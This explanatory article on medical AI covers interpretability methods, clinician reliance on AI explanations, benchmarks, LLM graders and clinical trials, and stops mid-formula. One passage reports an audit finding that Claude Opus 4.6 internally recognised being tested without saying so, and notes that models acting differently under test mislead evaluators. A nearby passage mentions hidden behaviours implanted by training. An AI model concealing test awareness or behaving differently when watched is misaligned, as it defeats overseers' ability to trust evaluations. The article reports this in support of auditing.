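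An autoencoder can have a very small reconstruction error and still lose something important. *PSF-Med* (2026) reports that an autoencoder left only 0.54% of the variation unexplained at one layer of MedGemma, with about 77 features active for each token. If missing insurance accounted for 0.3% of the variation, the autoencoder could lose it completely and still achieve that figure. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing an activation in a language model with the version rebuilt by an autoencoder of the time usually made the model's predictions about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth of the computing power.

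In their October 2026 review of ways to score clinical reasoning, Jiang and colleagues found no clinical study that performed causal mediation on a model's internal representations or measured the gap between a model's internal and written reasoning. They concluded that such work existed only in general interpretability research. The pre-eclampsia experiment fits that description, since it is a single medical example in a paper about a general-purpose model. But the review was not exhaustive. One person screened the sources, and the team did not keep a complete record of its searches.

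*PSF-Med*, which appeared eight months before the review, comes closer to what Jiang and colleagues were looking for. It examines why medical models that read images change their answers when somebody rephrases the question. The researchers chose the layer of MedGemma whose features best predicted these changes. A feature may predict a changed answer without causing it, so showing that it is a cause requires an intervention like the one on the pre-eclampsia features.

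*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) avoids part of the problem by building the features into the system. It trains sparse autoencoders for medical document search and ranks documents by comparing their features with the query's. The features therefore determine the ranking, but their labels could still be wrong, and the text encoder that supplies the activations remains opaque. A hospital could use such a system to find the right guideline for a patient with abdominal pain, but not to explain what a language model then wrote about her.

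### One patient at midnight

These methods are far from helping the clinician who has to decide about the woman with abdominal pain. Lindsey and colleagues say that when an attribution graph works, a trained person can usually get the overall picture in one or two hours but needs longer to confirm it. Each of their medical graphs explains a single word of output, and a discharge recommendation with a justification may be a hundred words long. The clinical notes would also be longer and messier than their textbook cases. Lindsey and colleagues caution that their example does not show the tools are advanced enough for anyone to trust a model's medical answers without a human expert.

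Metzger and colleagues imagine showing clinicians the most important features as a flowchart or a short text inside the patient record. A newer method, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), already produces text. It trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Both models receive a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original.

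A clinician could read such a description in seconds. But the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, and a fluent description of an activation could be as misleading as a fluent explanation of a diagnosis. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods, but nobody could do that for each patient during a night shift.

Even with a fast and perfect readout of the model, the clinician would learn only what caused the recommendation. She would still need a justification for sending this woman home.

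### Looking for a fault before release

A specialist who examines a model before release has weeks and can study thousands of cases. She doesn't need to explain everything. If a feature looks suspicious, she can check it with ordinary tests, so a false lead wastes some of her time but does not put a patient at risk.

Anthropic has already used natural language autoencoders, a method for examining a model's internals, to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not say so. A hospital would want to know this about a clinical model too, because test results can be misleading if a model behaves differently when it is being tested.

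Single neurons may also be more useful than researchers once thought. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in early models. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative values, taken separately) had one main function. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

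In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that additional training had put into open models. If these results hold up, an auditor could often skip the sparse autoencoder and study the model's neurons directly. Shone and Dunlap also tested methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and most appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A developer who tries to train a bias out of a clinical model might likewise only hide it, and tests of the model's output could miss the difference.

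However, a person might understand every neuron a model uses and still be unable to follow their combined effect. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

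A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence that a model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their method was quite likely to miss important computations. Suppose one in five discharge models relies on insurance, and an internal search detects this in a quarter of them, with no false alarms. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a model relies on insurance falls only from 20% to about 16%. A search that caught nine in ten would lower it to about 2%.

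Two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on specific safety problems. According to Lindsey's December 2026 update, Anthropic's team made a similar change over the preceding year. Its long-term aim had been to understand models' mechanisms fully, but it now gives more weight to work that could improve safety within 18 months, such as finding the causes of bad behaviour. Over the next few years, hospitals can therefore more realistically hope for better fault-finding than for a full explanation of each recommendation.

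### Why most hospitals cannot do this themselves

All of these methods require reading the model's activations, and most also require changing them. A hospital using a supplier's closed model can do neither. It can change the notes and run the model again, but it cannot look for the feature that caused any difference in the output. Anthropic's researchers could trace the pre-eclampsia answer because they had the model's weights. Outsiders would need the developer's permission to do the same.

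Hospitals that run open models have more interpretability tools to choose from. *PSF-Med* used a publicly available set of autoencoders made for the general-purpose model on which MedGemma is built, so the researchers did not have to train their own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released natural language autoencoders for several open models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved tool for reading the concepts in a model's middle layers, with a public demonstration on an open model.

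If no suitable autoencoder exists, someone has to train one for each layer of interest. Metzger and colleagues say this usually takes 500 to 3,000 hours on a specialised processor. At the $2 to $4 an hour they quote, each layer would cost $1,000 to $12,000, excluding physicians' pay for labelling the features. They suggest that medical institutions share the work and the cost. A large hospital group could afford the computing, but it would also need people who know how to test whether a feature does what its label describes.

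## Do explanations help people catch a wrong answer?

A clinician sees only the model's recommendation and what the software shows beside it, such as a paragraph of reasons, a highlighted phrase or a percentage. These additions might help her even if they do not accurately describe how the model reached its output. They are useful in practice if they lead people to rely on the model more when it is right and less when it is wrong.

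*Over-reliance* means following wrong advice, and *under-reliance* means rejecting correct advice. Suppose clinicians review 100 recommendations from the discharge model, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The only choices are discharge and admission, so anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation makes the right decision. The invented figures below compare two kinds of explanation with no explanation.

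| | Correct advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | All advice followed | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 | 10 | 66 | 66 |
| Persuasive explanation | 60 | 14 | 74 | 66 |
| Useful explanation | 60 | 6 | 66 | 74 |

With the persuasive explanation, clinicians follow the model eight more times, but their number of right decisions stays the same because four extra mistakes cancel four extra successes. They follow the model as often as before when given the useful explanation, but they are better at choosing when to follow it.

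A rise in average accuracy also does not show whether explanations help people catch wrong answers. Someone who accepted all 100 recommendations unread would be right 80 times, more often than in any row of the table. If a model is more accurate than its users, almost anything that makes them follow it more often will raise their accuracy, whether or not it helps them spot errors. Experimenters therefore need to report results for right and wrong advice separately.

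### Heat maps that showed the bias

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part online. Each read nine short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two cases came without AI, to measure the clinicians' unaided accuracy, and six came with a model's predictions. For 226 of the clinicians, the predictions included a heat map of the chest X-ray showing which areas had influenced the model. The other 231 saw only the predictions.

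Some of the models were biased on purpose. One rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common at that age. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Their accuracy then changed as follows, in percentage points:

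| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11 percentage points, and adding heat maps recovered only about 2 of those points. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the models' faults obvious and expected clinicians to notice them.

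This result suggests that even faithful explanations may not be enough to help people catch a wrong answer. An explanation can expose an error only if it contains some sign of the error and the reader recognises that sign. Here the sign was on the screen, but most of the harm remained. A clinician who saw a highlighted bone had to work out that the model was responding to age, and that age was a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia. She also saw only six predictions, too few to notice that the model treated all the oldest patients alike.

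### Written reasons for lay people and family doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of explanation: heat maps, which readers have to interpret themselves; written explanations, which need no such interpretation; and similar images with the same diagnosis. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026. An image classifier made the predictions, and GPT-4V, a separate OpenAI model that can process images, then wrote the explanations for them.

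In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was right about ten of them. Accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it. The table shows the change for each kind of help, in percentage points.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
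| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations have the best result in the last column, although the overall differences between the four kinds of help were not statistically significant. The other columns show that people given them simply followed the AI more, and that when the AI was wrong, written explanations lowered accuracy significantly more than the bare prediction did. The overall gain depends on the AI being right ten times out of twelve. If it were right only half the time and people reacted in the same way, written explanations would lower accuracy by about 4 points and the bare prediction by 3.

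The false explanations rarely contained invented details. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma and explained that the mole's two halves did not match. This was accurate, and asymmetry is a standard warning sign for melanoma, so a lay reader had no obvious reason to doubt the explanation. When the AI was wrong, written explanations also made people's confidence a less reliable sign of whether they were right.

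In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each image. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI's prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and the written explanation raised it by 17.7. The difference between these gains was not statistically significant, as DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) also notes. The experiment therefore does not show that the explanations made physicians less accurate than the prediction alone did.

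Physicians were better at judging when they were right if they had written explanations. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.494 with these explanations, compared with 0.084 without AI. This could matter even if a physician's first answer is no better, because a physician who knows she is unsure can order another test or ask a colleague. But only about 38 physicians would have seen each of the four kinds of help, and because the main comparison is with no AI at all, some of the improvement might have come from the AI's prediction rather than the explanation.

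Xu and colleagues also report that wrong advice barely affected the physicians' accuracy, and conclude that expertise protected them. But the physicians may simply have had little accuracy to lose. They were right about one time in nine, so they could have followed every wrong suggestion and scored almost the same. The lay participants began near 70%, so their accuracy could drop much more.

The researchers also tested 320 medical students on the same task. They classed participants as "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right. A higher proportion of the students were deferential, which supports the claim about expertise. But someone who ignored the AI and also got wrong the two or three hard cases it got wrong would count as deferential too.

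### Radiologists who saw the steps

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about written explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

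Radiologists who saw the steps were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues believe that the steps helped radiologists judge whether to trust the model, but their figures only partly support this. The ranges below depend on whether the explanation given with the diagnosis was correct.

| Format | Model's diagnosis correct | Radiologists agreed when it was correct | Radiologists agreed when it was wrong |
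|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five (first diagnosis) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists over-relied on the AI far less when they saw the steps than when they saw the ranked list. But they agreed with about three in ten wrong answers whether they saw the steps or only the diagnosis, so the steps did not help them catch more errors. They agreed with slightly more of the correct answers when they saw the steps, although some would have reached those diagnoses unaided.

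The model was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, in 16 cases out of 20 instead of 15. That one case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. The advantage of showing the steps remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the model was right, but it was no longer significant when they looked only at cases that the model got right in every format or wrong in every format. With only 23 or 24 radiologists in each of the two groups, the experiment is too small to settle whether the steps helped apart from the model's higher accuracy.

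The poor result for the ranked list is more surprising, since doctors learn to list alternatives so that they do not settle on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so readers stop looking for a sixth. If the discharge model listed five harmless causes of abdominal pain, the clinician might be slower to think of appendicitis.

### Outlines on a brain scan

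Under-reliance on AI in medicine may be more common than over-reliance, though warnings usually concern the latter. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations in six settings, including knee scans and heart tracings, in which over 300 medical professionals gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Their average accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points after they saw the AI's answer, and they failed to use good advice more often than they accepted bad advice.

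Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, found much the same with brain scans. Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced doctors and trainees looked for bleeding inside the skull. Each read the same 50 cases in three separate sessions: without AI, with only the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

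*The Lancet Digital Health* published the trial in October 2026. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) gives the trial's main result as an odds ratio of 1.84 for correct, annotated advice compared with no AI. For a reader who is right 80% of the time unaided, this would raise the odds of being right from 4 to 1 to about 7.4 to 1, or 88%.

That comparison combines the effect of the annotations with the effect of the prediction. The better evidence for the annotations is that they reduced under-reliance, especially in difficult cases where there was a bleed, so they mainly helped doctors accept right answers rather than catch wrong ones. A doctor who doubts the AI can look at the marked spot and see the blood.

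Under-reliance did more damage partly because the study included 40 cases where the AI was right and only 10 where it was wrong, so readers had four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. In a hospital whose model is wrong more often, over-reliance could be the bigger problem.

### Expertise, checking and time

These experiments contradict one another less than their headlines suggest, because much depends on what the reader already knows. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and compares the AI's with it, whereas a lay person may use the explanation to form an opinion. The woman with abdominal pain would be in the lay person's position if she read the discharge model's justification on her phone. Her emergency doctor would be somewhere between a lay person and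 an expert, knowing a great deal about abdominal pain but less about reading scans.

Expertise only partly protects people from following a wrong answer. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes a simulation in which six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms unaided, with AI, and with AI plus heat maps. They often followed the AI even when it was wrong. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, found that clinicians estimating the age of a fetus from images differed in how they responded to explanations. An average can therefore hide the fact that an explanation helped some clinicians and misled others.

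Explanations also help more when the reader can check them against something else. An outline around a bleed prompts the clinician to look at the scan again. A heat map over a bone shows where to look, but the clinician still has to guess why the model highlighted that area. The discharge model's written reasons are only partly easy to check. The clinician can confirm within seconds that the white-cell count is normal, but she is less likely to notice that the model left out the patient's steroids.

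Checking takes time, which may be why the annotations on the brain scans did not make reading significantly faster. Raghupathi (2026), in *Explainability in Deep Learning in Healthcare and Medicine*, argues that full explanations do harm in emergencies such as cardiac arrest, where reading them delays treatment. The woman with abdominal pain doesn't need a decision within seconds, but her clinician may have ten other patients waiting. The radiologists in the step-by-step experiment had no upper time limit, and their output averaged 189 words per case. A clinician who has time to read only the first sentence sees little more than the recommendation.

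When physicians see the AI's answer may also matter. When those in the skin experiment saw it with written reasons before giving their own, the proportion who were deferential rose by 19 percentage points. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy only if they came before physicians had formed a hypothesis. Both findings could be true, because early advice has more influence whether it is right or wrong. The best order therefore depends on how often the model is right. In the skin experiment, final accuracy was about the same with either order.

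### The explanations people prefer

Many researchers measure whether people like an explanation instead of whether it improves their decisions. In *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), physicians and people standing in for patients rated explanations of a diagnosis. Both groups valued explanations that gave causes and mechanisms. The patient stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the answer. In the discharge case, a counterfactual explanation might be, "If the white-cell count had been high, the recommendation would have been admission."

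This is useful when deciding how to talk to patients, since a counterfactual also suggests what should bring the woman back to hospital. But satisfaction with an explanation is a poor guide to accuracy. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment rated all three formats about equally helpful, although they did much worse with one than with another.

A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 118 non-experts preferred counterfactual images to two other methods for understanding, trust and satisfaction. Another experiment measured accuracy. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when a heat map was added to the prediction. The improvement from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The reviewers judged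 only eight studies, or 15.7% of those they assessed, to be at low risk of bias.

The clinicians Mingels and colleagues interviewed cared less about technical transparency than about guidance on how to act on an output. A warning is one form of such guidance. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes three experiments in which people classified invented tissue samples with the help of a biased AI. Warnings about its errors reduced the bias they picked up from it. With a warning such as "this model misses more cases in uninsured patients", clinicians would not have to work out what had gone wrong, as they would with a heat map, although somebody would have to discover the fault first.

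### From vignettes to a night shift

All the experiments on accuracy described here used vignettes, stored images or simulated cases, so none shows that explanations changed what happened to a patient. The participants could not examine anyone or order another test, and their mistakes harmed no one. Results in care can be less encouraging. EMJ's *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?* reports that AI did not significantly improve radiologists' detection of brain bleeds in 9,954 scans at one medical centre. That study tested AI assistance as a whole, so it does not show whether better explanations would have helped.

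Errors may also be much more common in the experiments than on a ward. In the skin and brain-scan studies, the AI was wrong in roughly one case in five or six, which gives people a reason to stay alert. If only 2% of the patients the discharge model clears should have stayed in hospital, a clinician may read dozens of sound justifications before she sees a bad one, and by then she may have stopped reading them closely.

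A hospital could run its own test on the 2,000 past patients its model would have discharged, 40 of whom came back and needed admission. It could mix those 40 cases with 160 in which discharge was right, show the model's justification to half the clinicians, and count wrong discharges and needless admissions separately. But the model would then be wrong in one case in five, as in the published experiments. Clinicians would have to read all 2,000 cases to see errors as rarely as they would on a real night shift.

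## What can testing and clinical trials show?

A hospital can test its discharge model with exam questions in an afternoon, while a randomised trial can take a year. The quick tests cover more cases, but the hospital learns less from them about whether patients will be better off.

| Test | What it measures | What the hospital still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Whether the model picks the right answer to a complete written case | Real notes are as clear as exam questions |
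| Conversations marked against a rubric | Whether a reply contains what physicians wanted to see | The rubric and the marker catch what matters |
| Simulated cases | Whether the model asks for the right information before deciding | Real patients resemble the simulated ones |
| Silent running | Whether the model is right about today's patients while nobody sees its output | Staff will use the output sensibly |
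| Trials that measure decisions | Whether people decide better with the model | Better decisions lead to better health |
| Trials that measure patient outcomes | Whether patients do better | The result holds for other hospitals, later versions and rare harms |

### Exam questions

ChatGPT-5 correctly answered 92 of the 100 MedQA questions in Afolabi and colleagues' study, which is good evidence that it has learned a lot of medicine. But the question writers had already chosen the relevant findings, stated them clearly and made sure one option was right. Nobody has done this for the notes of the woman with abdominal pain. The score was also fragile, as the tests with misleading hints showed.

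Scores can also be too high because the test questions have leaked into the training data, so the model may reproduce answers without working them out. Suppose a model has seen 30 of 100 questions and gets all of those right, but can answer only 80% of new ones. It will score 30 + 0.8 × 70 = 86%, and nobody can tell from the score that memory added 6 points. Testers can avoid this by using questions published after the model's training data end, but the next model may train on those questions too.

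### Conversations marked against a rubric

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is closer to the way people use a chatbot. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and the model has to write the next reply in each. A group of 262 physicians wrote the marking criteria, each of which adds or subtracts points:

score = points earned ÷ most points available

Suppose the woman asks a chatbot whether she can go home. A rubric invented for this example gives 7 points for telling her when to come back, 5 for asking which medicines she takes and 3 for plain wording. It subtracts 8 for claiming that her tests rule out appendicitis. A plainly worded reply that tells her when to come back scores 10 out of 15, or 67%, even though it omits the question that would reveal her steroid use. If it also makes the false claim about appendicitis, it scores 2 out of 15, or 13%.

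Graders using a rubric can deduct points for a dangerous sentence, which a multiple-choice test doesn't allow. But the physicians who write the rubric have to think of the danger in advance, and they may disagree about how many points to deduct. A good average score over thousands of conversations may also hide a few dangerous replies.

### When a language model does the marking

Physicians could not realistically mark 5,000 conversations again for every new model, so OpenAI used one of its own language models, GPT-4.1, to mark them. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) reviews the use of language models as markers in healthcare. In one study it describes, clinicians needed 1,618 hours to check 13,290 statements about 100 patients' hospital stays. In another, a language model marked a summary of a patient's records in 22 seconds, while physicians took about ten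 minutes, and its marks agreed closely with theirs.

How reliable such a marker is depends on what it judges. In a third study, five language models marked 1,080 answers to patients' questions, and the researchers compared each mark with the median of three expert ratings.

| What the models judged | Average agreement with the experts |
|---|---|
| Fit with scientific consensus | 98% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate content | 95% |
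| Likelihood of harm | 79% |
| Extent of harm | 70% |
| Missing content | 68% |
| Empathy | 49% |

The highest figures slightly overstate the models' ability to spot errors. Serious errors were rare, so a marker that passed every answer would also have agreed with the experts most of the time. However, the researchers planted 35 plausible answers that contradicted the scientific consensus, and the models caught almost all of them. The weak result for missing content is more worrying for a hospital, because a discharge recommendation that fails to account for the woman's steroids may contain no false statement.

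AI models used as markers can also favour text that resembles their own. Genovese and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 scored summaries by GPT-3.5 above human ones, even when human readers preferred the human summaries. A panel of several different models reduced such biases in one set of general tests, but a single well-instructed model was better than a panel at marking summaries of patient records.

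People who grade AI answers can have conflicts of interest. JMIR reports a dispute over studies comparing OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering service, with general-purpose models. In one study that favoured OpenEvidence, the company helped collect the data and paid the physicians who graded the answers, although the physicians did not know which system had written each one.

### Simulated patients

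Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until it commits to a diagnosis. Existing medical models typically receive all the symptoms and results at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version, in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and another looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.

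*Science* published the current results for MAI-DxO in October 2026. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for general physicians who had reference materials, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

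The gap between the system and the physicians depends partly on what the physicians could use. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians without references scored 22% on the hard cases. In the 2025 version, where nobody could look anything up, the system was four times as accurate as the physicians, compared with a little over twice as accurate in the *Science* study. The physicians also worked alone, whereas a hospital would normally ask specialists about such cases.

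In the 2025 version, another language model played the patient. It had the whole case file, including the diagnosis, but revealed a finding only when the doctor or system asked for it. If someone ordered a test that the published case did not mention, the model made up a realistic result, which may have fitted the diagnosis more neatly than a real one would. Physicians read 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possible problems and agreed that none had given away the diagnosis.

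A third language model graded whether the final diagnosis was right. Physicians graded 112 of the same diagnoses and disagreed with the model on five, four of which they thought it had graded too strictly. To guard against cases having leaked into the training data, Nori and colleagues held back the 56 newest, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. The system did about as well on these as on the older cases.

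For decisions about discharge, a more serious limitation of the 304 hard cases is that none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. A system that suspected serious disease in everyone would lose no accuracy on these cases, but in an emergency department it would keep people in hospital who should have gone home.

### A shortcut that passes the hospital's own test

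A model can do well on real patient records for the wrong reason. The best-known example involves an older kind of model that classifies images. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues reported on a neural network that learned to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. They measured the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above one without, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third.

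X-rays from different hospitals look different. For instance, technicians place small metal markers in the picture, and each hospital has its own. A network could identify where an X-ray came from almost perfectly. This was a strong clue to pneumonia, because about 34% of the X-rays from one hospital system showed it, compared with about 1% from the other. Ranking the X-rays by hospital system alone would have scored 0.861.

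The discharge model could take a similar shortcut. If the department has tended to send uninsured patients home quickly, a model that relies on insurance status will often match the decisions in the department's records. Testing on more of those records would not reveal the shortcut, but testing at another hospital where staff treat uninsured patients differently might.

### Running silently beside the staff

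In April 2026, *Science* published tests of an OpenAI model. Some of the tests used the cases of real patients whom Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston had already treated, and the researchers graded the model's diagnoses at three points between triage and hospital admission. Across the experiments, the model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026).

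Testing on past records can still overstate how well a model would perform on a live ward. A nurse may have added a line to a triage note an hour after it was written, or staff may have since corrected a mistake. In silent running, the hospital connects the model to its live records and stores the output where clinicians cannot see it. The model then works from the notes as they stand at that moment, even if the laboratory has not yet sent the white-cell count.

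Microsoft plans a related study at Beth Israel but has not given a start date. EconoTimes reports that patients will interact with MAI-DxO while researchers compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations.

A silent test cannot show what would happen if staff followed the model's advice. If the model recommends discharge but the clinician admits the patient, nobody learns how the patient would have done at home. The neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk would have passed a silent test, because those patients' care would not have changed.

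### Adding a person

People can get poor results from a model that does well on its own. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the British public. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a level of care, from self-care to an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, while a control group used their usual methods, such as a search engine.

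| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of help |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots given the scenario directly | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same chatbots | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group. They often left out important details and did not always use the chatbot's correct suggestions. Neither exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients had predicted these failures.

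The participants were acting out a scenario, and the chatbots, which included GPT-4o, are now old. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But a developer who tested the chatbots without users would have seen the 94.9% result and missed the problem.

### A randomised trial in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see patients on their own. As an officer types notes, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o, which returns a green, yellow or red signal along with advice. Korom and colleagues (2025) studied the tool with real patients in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*. According to Devex, the study covered nearly 40,000 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult. Several of the study's authors were affiliated with Penda.

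Fewer errors should mean healthier patients, and a later trial tested this directly. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They assigned officers instead of patients because an officer who used the tool for some patients could apply what they learned to the others.

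The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Researchers telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in, and a panel of family physicians judged the reported events.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction probably changed because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman,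 where most patients were in the AI group, the unadjusted figures would make the AI look worse than it was.

Neither result is statistically significant. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, but the plausible range is from 13 fewer failures to one more. They designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, so it gives good evidence against a very large benefit but does not rule out a modest one.

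The tool had a clearer effect on the clinical notes. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the panel was more likely to agree that the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan were appropriate when the officer had used AI Consult (odds ratio of about 1.7 for each). University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents this as better decision-making. That may be right, but officers could copy the model's suggestions into the notes, so the panel may partly have been judging text the model wrote. The trial found no significant improvement in antibiotic prescribing for fever or in the care of high blood pressure and child malnutrition.

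Officers also ignored a lot of sound advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the model's advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. The officers fully followed the advice in 20% of these visits and partly in 57%. The panel thought their choice was justified in only 28%. If staff had followed the tool more closely, it might have had a larger effect on patients, for better or worse.

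The results are also for an old model, a version of GPT-4o from May 2025. By the time *Nature Medicine* published them in summer 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.4. Hospitals that insist on outcome trials will therefore often have to decide whether to use a model that no such trial has tested.

### Harms too rare for a trial to find

Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest, a sign of a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. She credits AI Consult with helping her catch it. "That child would have just gone home," she says. One such case, or a rare case in which the model's advice kills someone, could matter more than dozens of slow recoveries from a sore throat, but it would hardly change a failure rate of 2%.

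The Nairobi trial had too few hospital admissions and deaths for a useful comparison, with 14 patients affected in the AI group and 17 in the control group. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with a confidence interval of 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool might have cut the odds of these events by more than half or nearly doubled them. The panel did not attribute any of these admissions or deaths to AI Consult.

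A common rule of thumb shows how large a trial would have to be:

patients in each group ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

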